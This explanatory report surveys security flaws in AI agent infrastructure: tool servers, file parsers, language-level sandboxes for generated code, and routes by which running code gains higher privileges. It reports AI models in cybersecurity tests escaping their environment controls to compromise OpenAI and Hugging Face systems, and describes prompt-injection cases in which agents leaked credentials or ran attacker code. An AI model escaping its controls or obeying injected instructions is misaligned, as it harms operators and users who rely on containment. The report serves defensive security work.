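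Path traversal exposes files but does not run code directly. On a developer's laptop, the exposed files may include access keys and scripts that run automatically.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling-Core package* lists a 2026 path flaw in docling-core, a document library. When downloading a file, versions from 1.5.0 up to but not including 2.74.1 accepted a file name from the remote server and could turn it into a local path outside the download folder. An operator who had upgraded to 2.48.4 to fix the YAML flaw would still have this one.

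### Which flaws are most common in tool servers

Two research teams have compiled datasets of MCP vulnerabilities, both running to February 2026. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched NVD and the repositories of 100 MCP servers and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Eighteen came from issue reports users filed with the projects. He and colleagues used only CVE records. They started with 119, many about unrelated products that share the abbreviation MCP, and kept 24. Eleven of those were in servers, and the rest were in client applications and development kits.

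| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues, servers | He and colleagues, servers only |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | 1 |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a local server) | 4 | 1 |
| Server-side request forgery (the server fetches an address it should not) | 3 | 0 |
| Code injection or remote code execution | 2 | 1 |
| SQL injection (input changes a database query) | 2 | 0 |
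| Other | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 11 |

Command injection and path traversal together make up about two thirds of the server flaws in both datasets (36 of 53 and 7 of 11). Command injection is the more common of the two in Shi and colleagues' dataset, while path traversal is more common among the server flaws in He and colleagues' smaller one. The larger dataset is the better guide, since three of the 11 server flaws in the smaller one come from mcp-server-git alone. Command injection also outnumbers path traversal, seven to five, across all 24 of He and colleagues' records. The two teams drew on many of the same public records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

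Many of these flaws seem to be in tools that were built for something other than running commands but start a command-line program internally. Shi and colleagues classified 1,856 tools from the 100 servers by purpose, and only 5% existed to run terminal commands, yet half of the vulnerabilities were command injection. The gap suggests this pattern, but the two figures come from different sets of servers and are not directly comparable.

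Forty of the 53 flaws took effect when the agent called a tool, which is when the server receives the arguments the model has chosen. To test whether a model would pass on hostile arguments, Shi and colleagues wrote 792 prompts designed to trigger the flaws and gave them to GPT-4o. Many were disguised with known techniques for getting around a model's refusals. With no added defence, 56.61% of the attempts succeeded. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one may refuse more often, but the server would be just as vulnerable to the arguments that got through.

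The fixes for these flaws that Shi and colleagues could examine changed an average of 203.6 lines of code in more than three files. Of 41 fixes, four left the flaw exploitable. One of their examples is Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain formatted text. It would fetch almost any address the model gave it, including pages on the server's own private network. The developers restricted it to ordinary web addresses outside private ranges, but a user then pointed out that the new check could also be bypassed. An incomplete fix in PyYAML likewise led to a second CVE.

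Both datasets count flaws that people have found and reported, and some kinds are easier to find than others. An unchecked argument passed to a command line, for example, is visible in a few lines of code. Both teams also searched for records that mention MCP, so they would miss a flaw recorded under the name of a library that the server uses, such as PyYAML, whose record doesn't mention MCP. This may explain why neither dataset has a category for unsafe deserialisation or memory errors, and the missing categories are not evidence that tool servers are free of such flaws.

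### Memory errors in parsers and browsers

Python checks every access to a list and raises an error if a program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list. C and C++ generally leave that check to the programmer. Many Python libraries that handle files are thin layers over C or C++ code, which is much faster than Python. In Anthropic's hosted container, for example, pillow uses C code to decode images, and pypdfium2 is a Python layer over PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser.

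Suppose an image file gives its size as 100 by 100 pixels, and the parser reserves memory for 10,000 pixels. If the file then supplies 12,000 and the parser doesn't count them, the last 2,000 overwrite whatever is next in memory. Usually the program crashes. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the code that the program will run next. An attacker who controls the extra bytes may be able to replace that address and make the process run what they want, even though the file contains no command or template and the parser has no feature for running instructions.

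This is harder to exploit than the flaws above. Operating systems place code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals where things are. An attack may also work on one build of a library and only crash another. But if the harness automatically restarts a failed tool process, the attacker can try again after each crash.

The fix is usually to check sizes before writing any data. In CVE-2023-4863, for example, a malformed image could make libwebp, a library that decodes WebP images, write past the end of a table it used for decompression. The patched version first checks that the image's data is valid, and reserves more memory if the table would be too small. The 2023 flaw predates most of today's agent software, but it shows how widely one native library can spread. Chrome used libwebp, and so did pillow, whose installation packages included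 their own copy. Updating Chrome did not update pillow's copy, so an agent that opened images with an old pillow was exposed even if it never visited a web page.

Browser engines have a larger version of this problem, and an agent that browses the web runs one on pages written by strangers. An engine contains parsers for images, fonts, video and page layout, as well as a compiler that turns each page's scripts into machine code while they run. To produce fast code, the compiler assumes, for example, that a certain value will always be a number. If a script can break an assumption that the compiler failed to check, the engine may treat a number as a memory address, or the reverse. The fix restores the missing check or stops the compiler from making the assumption.

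A web page also gives an attacker more to work with than an image does, because the page's scripts can examine how the browser engine behaves and adjust the attack as it runs. Browser makers expect some of these attacks to succeed, so they run each page's code in a process with very few permissions. An attacker who takes over that process normally needs another flaw to reach the user's files.

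## Libraries that are meant to confine generated code

The flaws described so far let data run as code by mistake. Many agents also run code on purpose, because the model answers a question by writing a short program. Some applications run that program through a library designed to confine it. If that library has a flaw, the program gains the privileges of the process it runs in.

### How a language-level sandbox works

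Suppose a company lets its staff ask questions about a table of sales. Someone asks which region sold the most, the model writes some Python to add up the columns, and the application runs it. In ordinary Python, generated code can also open files, run commands and contact other servers, because the language offers these functions to every program.

A language-level sandbox runs generated code in the same interpreter or process as the application but is meant to keep that code from using dangerous functions. (An interpreter is the program that executes Python or JavaScript.) Some libraries hide built-in functions or block imports of modules outside an approved list. Others parse the code before it runs and reject it if it contains a forbidden name.

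Hugging Face's agent library, smolagents, replaces the standard interpreter with its own. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, this interpreter imports only what the developer has listed, caps the number of operations to stop endless loops, and performs only operations that its own developers defined in advance. The JavaScript library vm2 uses proxies, wrappers that intercept each attempt to use an object and either allow or block it.

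### Why one omission is enough

The operating system gives a confined script the same permissions as the application around it, just as it does with a parsing library. The sandbox library is therefore the only trust boundary between the model's code and those permissions, and it is itself ordinary code running in the application's process.

The objects inside the process are also connected. In Python, a script can follow an object to its class, the class to its functions, and a function to the module that defined it, which may have imported a module for running system commands. JavaScript objects inherit from shared parent objects and have similar connections. The application has to give the script at least one object to work on, such as the sales table. The sandbox's developers must block every path from that object to a dangerous function, because an attacker can use any path they miss.

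New language features can add escape paths after the developers have finished the library. A vm2 flaw from 2026 involved an error type recently added to JavaScript. Filters can also miss harmful code because they inspect it before it runs, while its effect can depend on values it computes later. A filter that rejected every doubtful case would also reject much of the code people want the agent to run.

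### PandasAI and the argument for isolation

PandasAI turns questions about data into Python code and runs the result. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers examined an internal analytics tool that used PandasAI. The library filtered the generated code for dangerous operations. The testers used prompts to make the model write code that ran commands on the machine. This code got past the filter by using functions from other libraries that the approved libraries had imported.

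This flaw is CVE-2024-12366, but the problem was already public. NVIDIA's timeline starts with an outside researcher's report in April 2023.

NVIDIA concludes that filtering can add a layer of defence but cannot replace isolation. A filter has to anticipate every harmful program, including ones that use approved functions in unexpected ways. An isolated environment limits what any program can reach, even if nobody predicted the attack. If each user has a separate environment, a successful attack stays within that user's session.

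PandasAI's maintainers responded by adding an agent that uses a language model to check whether code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the agent open to further bypasses. The container's protection does not depend on recognising the code as hostile.

NVIDIA promotes its own agent software in the same article, and the PandasAI case alone cannot show that every filter will fail. The later history of similar libraries is stronger evidence for NVIDIA's argument.

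### Five later cases

In all five cases below, the library was meant to confine code written by someone else. The "Fixed in" column gives the release that fixed the flaw in that row.

| Library and flaw | Intended boundary | General cause | Authority exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, CVE-2025-5120 | A Python interpreter limited to approved modules and functions | Approved modules and functions led to forbidden ones | Whatever the agent's process could reach on the host | 1.17.0 |
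| Langroid, CVE-2026-54769 | Evaluation of model-written expressions with an empty set of local names | Python's built-in functions remained available | Commands on the host, with the application's permissions | 0.65.2 |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-39888 | A separate process with fewer built-ins and a list of blocked attributes | The default mode had an incomplete list | Files, credentials and network access of the process's account | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
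| Cohere Terrarium, CVE-2026-5752 | Python running inside a Node.js process, in a container | A stand-in object remained connected to Node.js's own objects | Root inside the container | 1.0.1, the final release |
| vm2, no CVE listed | JavaScript behind proxies, with outside modules limited to one folder | The permitted folder contained vm2 itself, which loaded outside the sandbox | Files and commands available to the application | 3.11.7 |

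GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists every smolagents release before 1.17.0 as affected and notes that the interpreter checked code both before and during execution. Code could still escape by using features that the checks allowed.

Langroid is a framework for building applications on language models. Its agent for tables has the model write expressions in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and evaluates them. Rapid7 explains that the flaw applied when the `full_eval` setting was on. Langroid cleared one of the two sets of names that an expression can use, but Python adds its built-in functions to the other set unless a developer prevents it, so expressions could still use them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54769* cites the project's advisory and gives the same fixed version.

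PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, could run code in two ways. The default mode, labelled "sandbox", ran it in a separate process and blocked only 11 attribute names. The other mode ran it directly in the application and blocked more than 30. OSV's copy of the reviewed advisory, *GHSA-qf73-2hrx-xprp* (2026), explains that the names needed to escape were on the longer list but missing from the shorter one. The sandbox had the weaker filter because the developers had maintained the two lists separately.

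Once the filter failed, the separate process gave little protection. It ran on the same machine and could still use the network and read source code, credentials and login keys. A separate process gives code its own memory, but it protects the application's files only if it runs under an account or in a container with fewer permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-39888 Detail* confirms that releases before 1.5.115 had the flaw. The advisory's original text lists no patched version because it predates the fix.

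These records show that the flaws existed, but not that criminals used them. For Langroid, MITRE's record notes only a proof of concept. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* includes a statistical forecast for Terrarium, dated 30 September 2026, that gives a 0.22% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days. That forecast covers the whole internet, so it is little help in estimating the risk to one company whose agent runs code for strangers.

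### Fixed versions that did not stay fixed

Among the libraries in the table that still receive patches, only Langroid and vm2 are listed with the latest fix in the records discussed here. An operator who upgraded smolagents to 1.17.0 was exposed again within weeks of the advisory. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025), published that September, describes another escape from the same interpreter, which did not fully check special Python attributes. This flaw, CVE-2025-9959, affected every release before 1.21.0.

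The two smolagents flaws have severity scores of 10 and 7.6, although both let code escape the same sandbox. JFrog notes that an attacker needs prompt injection to make the agent write the hostile code. This is hard when only trusted staff write prompts and the agent reads only their files, but much easier when the agent reads web pages.

Langroid's developers had already tried twice to secure the same feature before the `full_eval` flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-381* (2026) covers the original flaw, CVE-2025-46724, in which text from a user could reach the pandas evaluator and run as code. Version 0.53.15 added a filter. According to VulDB's *Langroid 0.53.4/0.53.15 TableChatAgent code injection*, one of the filter's checks returned a negative answer instead of raising an error to stop the evaluation. The filter also left internal attributes accessible, and the two faults together allowed code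 execution again until version 0.59.32.

PraisonAI also had a series of bypasses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026), dated 29 May, reports one that worked despite the patches for three earlier ones, including the flaw in the table. The fix is in praisonaiagents 1.6.40, which Rapid7 matches to version 4.6.40 of the main PraisonAI package. Version 1.5.115 of praisonaiagents, which an earlier advisory recommended, is therefore still vulnerable.

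These libraries failed repeatedly because each patch blocked a reported bypass, while the generated code kept running with the same authority and access to many of the same objects. Installing the patches was still worthwhile because published bypasses are easy to copy, but the number of patches does not show how many bypasses remain.

AI tools may also make the remaining paths easier to find. The researcher who found the Terrarium flaw used AI assistance, and GitLab found the vm2 flaw in the table with its own automated AI tools. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on bypasses being tedious to find.

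### A copied example in vm2

vm2 has the longest record of escapes among these libraries. Its maintainer, Patrik Simek, discontinued it after another critical flaw in July 2023, then revived it in late 2025. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported in January that he expected people to find new bypasses and was pointing users who needed stronger isolation to other tools.

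The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists a dozen more vulnerabilities found by May, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10. One bypassed a patch from 2023. The fixes were spread across four releases, so version 3.11.0, which fixed seven of the flaws, still contained three others.

One of those three concerned an option called `nesting`, which lets sandboxed code create its own sandboxes. Sinha (2026) reported in *vm2*, a message to a security mailing list, that the inner sandbox did not inherit the outer one's restrictions. Confined code could therefore give itself permissions that the developer had refused. Version 3.11.1 rejected the dangerous combination of settings when a developer specified every setting explicitly. GitLab later recorded that omitting one produced the same combination without triggering the check,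 which led to another fix in 3.11.4.

The option is still available. Socket's *vm2*, a comparison of package versions, shows that the documentation now calls it "an escape hatch" and warns developers not to enable it for untrusted code. This is reasonable because some trusted programs need the feature, but an up-to-date vm2 can still be configured unsafely.

The flaw fixed in 3.11.7 is more troubling because developers could be exposed to it by following the instructions. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* traces it to the first example in vm2's own README, the package's introductory page. The example let sandboxed code load outside modules, but only from the project's folder. This restriction is weaker than it looks because in a normal project the folder also contains the installed libraries, including vm2.

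This flaw was serious because of a second setting, which by default made vm2 load permitted outside modules with the application's full access instead of inside the sandbox. Confined code could therefore get an unconfined copy of vm2 and use it to escape. Applications that did not let sandboxed code load outside modules were not exposed.

GitLab tested version 3.11.7 and found that it blocked the reported attack. But if a developer keeps a broad folder and the default loading mode, untrusted code can still load other packages with full access, and any of them might offer another way out of the sandbox. GitLab therefore tells developers to upgrade, limit the folder to the files the code needs, and set `context` to `'sandbox'` so that modules load inside the sandbox. For truly untrusted code, it recommends containers or separate processes instead.

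A version check cannot find this remaining problem, since two applications with vm2 3.11.7 can have very different exposure. It might also have missed the original flaw. Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting vm2 package, versions &lt;3.11.7* (2026) gives the disclosure date as 24 August and lists no CVE, so a scanner that relied only on CVE records would not have detected the flaw.

### Root access and a final patch in Terrarium

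Terrarium is an open-source Python sandbox from the AI company Cohere. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a container for running code written by users or language models. Inside the container, a Node.js process runs Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly programs run in their own area of memory and can contact the outside only through connections that the surrounding program provides.

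Some Python packages expect to run in a web browser, so the Terrarium sandbox gave them an imitation of the browser's document object. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that the developers created this imitation as an ordinary JavaScript object. The object inherited connections to the rest of Node.js, and code could use them to escape the sandbox without any failure in WebAssembly's memory separation.

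The public description of the flaw refers to root privileges on a "host process", which means the Node.js process inside the container, not necessarily the physical machine. Code running as root there could still change system files, read environment variables and contact databases or internal services on the container's network. The same flaw would have exposed less if Terrarium had run under an ordinary account. CERT Coordination Center also warns that an attacker might go on to escape from the container, which is a separate step.

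At first, operators had no patch they could rely on. The centre notified Cohere on 19 February 2026 and published its note on 21 April. Early on, outlets such as BeyondMachines reported that nobody maintained Terrarium and that no fix would come. The centre revised its note on 24 April to name version 1.0.1 as the patch. It also reported that Cohere had archived the project and that 1.0.1 was the final release.

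The CVE record that CIRCL reproduces still conflicts with the centre's note. It lists 1.0.1 as affected and was last updated the day before that revision. The note is the better guide because it is newer and addresses the patch directly, but a scanner that uses the CVE record may flag the patched version. In either case, upgrading is at best a temporary fix. If someone finds another connection of this kind, users will have to repair Terrarium themselves or replace it at short notice.

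### What these sandboxes are still good for

The usual argument for language-level sandboxes is that they are fast and simple. Code in the application's own process starts immediately and can use a table that is already in memory. The developer doesn't need a container service or an account with an outside company. SourcePulse's *cohere-terrarium by cohere-ai* lists similar advantages for Terrarium, including quick execution and low hosting costs.

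The speed advantage is smaller than it was. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes several alternatives for smolagents, including Docker containers and hosted virtual machines. It gives a start-up time of under 25 milliseconds for virtual machines from one provider, Blaxel, when they resume from hibernation. That figure assumes favourable conditions and excludes network delay. But a model often takes seconds to write the code, so most users would not notice such a short wait.

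Simplicity is a better argument for running generated code inside the application, because an application that uses an isolated environment has to send data to it and read the results. If the application does this with pickle, Python's format for saving objects, the deserialisation problem recurs, and a compromised environment may be able to return a file that runs code in the application. Hugging Face therefore makes plain JSON data the default for its remote executors and advises developers to allow pickle only when they fully trust the environment.

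Some designs within a single process are also stronger than others. The package isolated-vm, which vm2's maintainer suggests as an alternative, gives each script a separate instance of the JavaScript engine, so the script and the application share far fewer objects. They still share a process, so a memory error in the engine could defeat the separation. For smolagents, Hugging Face offers Pyodide inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime that grants minimal permissions by default. A leak like Terrarium's would probably expose less there, because the Deno process would itself have little access.

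As an extra layer, a language-level sandbox can stop many ordinary mistakes. A limit on operations ends a runaway loop, and a short list of allowed imports prevents a model from using a network library its task does not require. Hugging Face reported using its interpreter in many cases without seeing damage, which is plausible for models that were not trying to do harm. On the same page, it called the interpreter "not watertight" and gave the example of a model that fills a disk by saving thousands of images with an approved library.

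Hugging Face's later documentation is less consistent. Its reference page describes the local interpreter as suitable for untrusted code, but elsewhere Hugging Face calls it a first layer and says no solution is completely safe. The more cautious description is more accurate, because the interpreter has had at least two published escapes and the agent runs the model's code in the developer's own environment by default.

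A developer can keep the convenience of these libraries by running the process that uses them in a container or virtual machine with no valuable credentials. Code that escapes the library can then access what that environment contains, as it could have without a sandbox library. Without such a boundary, the developer should give the process only the access they would be willing to give the code's author directly.

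## How running code gains higher privileges

Code that gets in through a vulnerable library starts with the permissions of the process that loaded the library. In a coding agent's sandbox, the agent may already have those permissions. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators let such agents run code by design, so running code there doesn't require an exploit. For example, if the agent opens a PDF with an outdated parser, a flaw in the parser gives the agent no new permissions. The same kind of flaw in a process with more access could expose the operator's keys or allow control of the whole machine.

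| Where the flaw is | Example | What it exposes | What a coding agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own restricted process | A PDF parser in a script the agent runs | The files and network access of that session | Little or nothing |
| A more privileged helper inside the sandbox | A root service that attaches folders | The whole sandbox, including other sessions in it | Control over restrictions enforced inside the sandbox |
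| The harness outside the sandbox | A library that saves and reloads conversations | The operator's keys, or the user's own account on a laptop | Authority the sandbox was meant to withhold |
| A service the sandbox may contact | A package mirror that processes the files it stores | The service's account, data and network connections | A position outside the sandbox, often shared with other environments |
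| The kernel or virtual-machine software | Kernel code that handles network traffic | The machine that this software controls | Everything on that machine |

The table includes the kernel, although it is not a library in the ordinary sense, because code that enters through a library often needs a kernel flaw to gain higher privileges.

### Two routes upward

Running code can gain privileges that the security design did not grant it. It can either use authority already within its reach or exploit a second flaw in a program that has more authority.

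The most familiar kind of authority that code in a sandbox can reach is a credential, such as a database password in an environment variable. Another is write access to a folder that programs on the host also use, which lets code in the sandbox influence those programs. A third is a service account, an identity that a cloud platform gives to a program instead of a person. A process running under that identity may be able to read every storage area the account can read, even if the task needs only one.

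This route needs no second bug, so patching cannot prevent it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. No software had failed, and the credentials were stored where Claude could read them.

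The other route depends on a flaw in a more privileged program that accepts input from the compromised process, such as a file, a network request or a call to the kernel. Updating that program can close the route until someone finds another flaw.

The difference can have a large effect on the risk. Suppose a PDF parser has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, and the kernel beneath it also has a 5% chance. These rates are assumed for illustration. If the two are independent, an attacker who needs both flaws has this chance of finding them:

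0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If the parser's process also holds the password to a customer database, an attacker needs only the parser flaw to reach that database, and the chance of success rises to 5%. A coding agent can already run code without a parser flaw, so it needs only a usable kernel flaw to gain higher privileges, and the chance of that is also 5%.

The flaws in the parser and the kernel may not be independent. A virtual machine's image usually includes a kernel, so an image that nobody has rebuilt for a year is likely to have both an old parser and an old kernel. A container uses the host's kernel, so rebuilding its image updates the parser but not the kernel.

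### The agent's own process

A stranger who exploits a flawed parser by sending a malicious PDF gains the coding agent's permissions, even where the agent itself gains nothing from the flaw. The stranger could also try prompt injection, but the model may refuse to follow the injected instructions. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. A parser flaw can bypass the model's refusal, because the parser may run the stranger's code before the model sees any text from the file.

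Asking the user for approval doesn't help much either, because the request would show an ordinary command to open a PDF, which is what the user wanted. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

Such a flaw gives an agent the ability to run code if it did not already have it. Whether or not the agent could run code before, the amount of harm depends on what else the process can access.

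### What IBM's testers found in two containers

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The products had much the same weaknesses as open-source agents, although the researchers had expected that they might have fewer or subtler ones, since companies usually have stricter coding standards and security reviews.

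One AI assistant helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a developer labeled a report, the assistant read the report, examined a copy of the project and proposed a fix. Anyone who could file a report could therefore write text that the assistant would read, including text that the normal web page did not display.

The assistant had a terminal tool restricted to a list of approved commands. Some of these commands could start other programs, which the list's creators had not anticipated. The testers used instructions hidden in a bug report to get the assistant to run code of their choice on its host platform.

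From the container, they could then connect to their own server on the internet and access cloud storage with copies of the other projects that used the assistant. A person who could only file a bug report on one project could therefore reach the code of others. This escalation needed no flaw in the kernel or the container software, because the container's existing access was enough.

The other product was a platform on which customers could design their own agents. It offered a Python interpreter and a way to add custom tools, so its users were supposed to be able to run code. The testers looked at what that code could do beyond its intended scope, and found four main weaknesses in the container:

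| Weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No limits on outbound connections | Code could send data to any outside server |
| Very little filtering of system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel | Code could try many kernel functions that the agent did not need |
| Leftover certificates, internal service addresses and system details | Code could learn which other systems were nearby |
| Storage that persisted between container instances | One user could come across files from another user's session |

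Of the four weaknesses, only the one in system call filtering mainly concerns exploiting a second flaw. The other three left data, information or connections accessible to any code in the container.

The descriptions leave some doubt about how serious the leftovers were. Eykholt and colleagues call them sensitive, but a root certificate is normally public, and an internal address is not a credential. These items would help an intruder decide where to go next, but would not necessarily let the intruder in. Eykholt and colleagues also say the persistent storage creates a risk of leaks between users, but they do not report finding another customer's data.

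The testers entered the GitHub assistant through prompt injection and its terminal tool, and the agent-building platform through its own code-running features. Neither entry used a known library flaw, so the tests cannot show how often vulnerable libraries lead to break-ins. They do show what an attacker could have reached through a vulnerable parser in the same containers.

The development teams had assumed their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Its monitoring failed to flag the testers' activity, which came from trusted internal services instead of outside addresses. Activity from code running through a flawed library could go unflagged for the same reason.

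Two products are a small sample, and both may have changed since 2025. The team had the source code and an infrastructure diagram for the GitHub assistant, which made the work faster, but the team argues that a determined outsider could have worked out similar information by using the product.

### A more privileged helper inside the sandbox

A sandbox often needs a program with higher privileges than the agent, for example to create accounts, attach folders or apply network rules. In the local version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, each session runs under its own temporary account inside a virtual machine. The Hacker News reports that a separate program running as root attaches the folders the user selected.

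A helper of this kind becomes a target if it reads anything the agent can write. Suppose it uses a vulnerable YAML parser to load a settings file that the agent can edit. Code in the file would then run as root, whereas the same flaw in the agent's own script would only allow code that the agent could have run anyway.

Root access inside a sandbox gives code less control than root access to the host, but it can still remove several layers of protection. Code with root access can usually read other sessions' files and change restrictions that the sandbox's own kernel enforces. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine would still work if an agent gained root there, because software outside the virtual machine enforces them.

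SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin got a Windows helper service to run commands as root inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That objection is reasonable for the user's own files, which such an attacker may already be able to access. Still, the case shows that a helper can have the authority to override an agent's restrictions.

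A helper may also have its own bundled copy of a parser, which stays the same when someone updates the agent's Python environment.

### The harness outside the sandbox

A flaw in the harness usually exposes more than a flaw in the sandbox, because the harness may have the operator's keys and can start tool calls. The langchain-core library flaw described earlier, for example, can affect the harness. An attacker can trigger it without breaking out of the sandbox, because the harness processes the model's responses.

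Moving the harness, the program that runs the agent, changes the consequences of such a flaw. Cowork's harness originally ran inside the virtual machine under an ordinary Linux account. Nothing worked if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

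This argument works well for generated code, but it doesn't cover flaws in the program that moved. If a library in that program mishandled a model response or a tool result, an attacker's code would now start on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine. The move makes Cowork more reliable, but it also makes it more important to keep the harness's libraries up to date.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke their dependencies, and some had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. A command injection flaw in one of these servers would therefore expose whatever the server can access on the computer.

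The harness may also read project files before the user has agreed to trust them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Three of them let code run before the user had consented to anything. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading and acting on a project's settings.

Other programs on the host can create a similar problem. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* covers seven findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Typically, the agent wrote a file inside the project folder, which it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file. Cursor and OpenAI patched flaws in their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity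 findings as valid but rated them hard to exploit and did not patch them.

Most of these problems came from excessive trust in files, commands and local services, and the report does not attribute them to outdated libraries. But a malformed file in the same shared folder could also reach a vulnerable parser. Editors preview images and search tools index documents, often automatically. If one of these programs uses an outdated library, processing a file from the sandbox could run code under the user's account, even though the agent never contacted the program directly.

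### OpenClaw and the missing internal boundary

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users control through messaging apps. It can run commands, use a browser and manage files on the user's computer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the code that connects OpenClaw's language model to these functions.

One part of that code builds the prompt, and others interpret the model's reply, choose a tool, load add-ons, store memories, contact other servers and check permissions. Zhang and colleagues found that all these parts run with the same privileges on the user's computer. No boundary inside the program contains a fault in one part, so the fault can expose everything the assistant is allowed to do.

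The permission check can block a tool call that goes through it, but it can't restrain hostile code already running elsewhere in the same process. For example, if the component that stores memories uses a vulnerable library to load a file, hostile code in that file could read the user's documents without making a tool call.

OpenClaw can run tools in a container, but its main session has no sandbox by default, according to Eykholt and colleagues, who studied its code as of February 2026. They also warn that OpenClaw can modify its own program files and settings, so hostile instructions might lead it to switch off its protections. Its permission rules apply at several levels with complicated priorities, which makes it easier for users to weaken them by accident.

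Zhang and colleagues also compiled a set of publicly disclosed OpenClaw vulnerabilities. They started with all 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. After dropping 130 for which they could not recover the fix and 26 with no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan, they had 446. The severity ratings, which they took from the advisories, were as follows:

| Severity | Advisories | Share |
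|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 3% |
| High | 134 | 30% |
| Medium | 250 | 56% |
| Low | 50 | 11% |

The largest category, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which someone could do something the program should have refused. Path traversal accounted for 31 advisories, command injection for 30 and server-side request forgery for 20.

Command injection made up about 7% of the OpenClaw advisories, compared with half of the tool-server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that OpenClaw handles many users, message channels and permissions, which leaves more room for mistakes about who may do what. A typical tool server has a narrower job, often passing arguments to another program.

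These 446 flaws were in OpenClaw's own code, so the figure does not measure the risk from its third-party libraries. Zhang and colleagues may also have excluded some library flaws, because they dropped advisories whose fixes contained no JavaScript or TypeScript, such as a fix that only changed a dependency's version number in the manifest. The total is large partly because people were closely examining a popular new program, so it does not show that OpenClaw is less secure than agents with fewer published advisories.

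The researchers then tested how well automated code scanners could find these flaws. With their standard security rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of 217 advisories set aside for testing, and CodeQL detected 13.8%. Rules written specifically for agent software raised Semgrep's rate to 66.8% and CodeQL's to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because a detection counted if the scanner flagged any line in a file that the fix had changed, even an unrelated one.

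The researchers checked 50 findings from a current version of OpenClaw by hand, and only six were real. The other 44 were false alarms that would still have taken a developer time to investigate.

### A service the sandbox may contact

A sandbox with no general internet access may still have access to a few services, such as a database or a package mirror (a server that stores copies of software for other machines to install). These services run under their own accounts and process data from the sandbox. A vulnerable library in one of them can let an attacker run code outside the sandbox, even if the sandbox has no flaw.

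A package mirror lets an operator keep many sandboxes off the public internet while still allowing them to install libraries. But the mirror has to accept requests from the sandboxes and fetch packages from elsewhere, so it usually has network access that they lack. If every sandbox uses the same mirror, one flaw in it can connect environments that the operator meant to keep apart.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls on their environment and compromised OpenAI's internal research systems and parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Library-type flaws were involved, but in the services the models contacted. OpenAI reported unsafe deserialisation in its package mirror and unsafe template evaluation at Hugging Face, two of the classes of flaw described earlier. Exposed credentials also played a large part.

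Keeping the mirror's software up to date would not have been enough to prevent this, because some of its flaws were previously unknown. Sharing one credential for the mirror across many workloads was also dangerous, because it gave agents in separate environments access to the same store of files.

Even a service with no flaw can give a sandbox more authority than its operator intended. Cowork's virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's documents through that connection to someone else's account. The network filter checked which server the data was going to, but not which account would receive it. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use another account's key.

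Anthropic now advises treating permission to contact a service as permission to use everything the service offers. The danger from a vulnerable library therefore depends partly on functions the agent never uses. For example, an agent may need a storage service only to download one file, but if the service also converts uploaded documents, the agent may be able to reach a flaw in the conversion library.

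### The kernel and virtual-machine software

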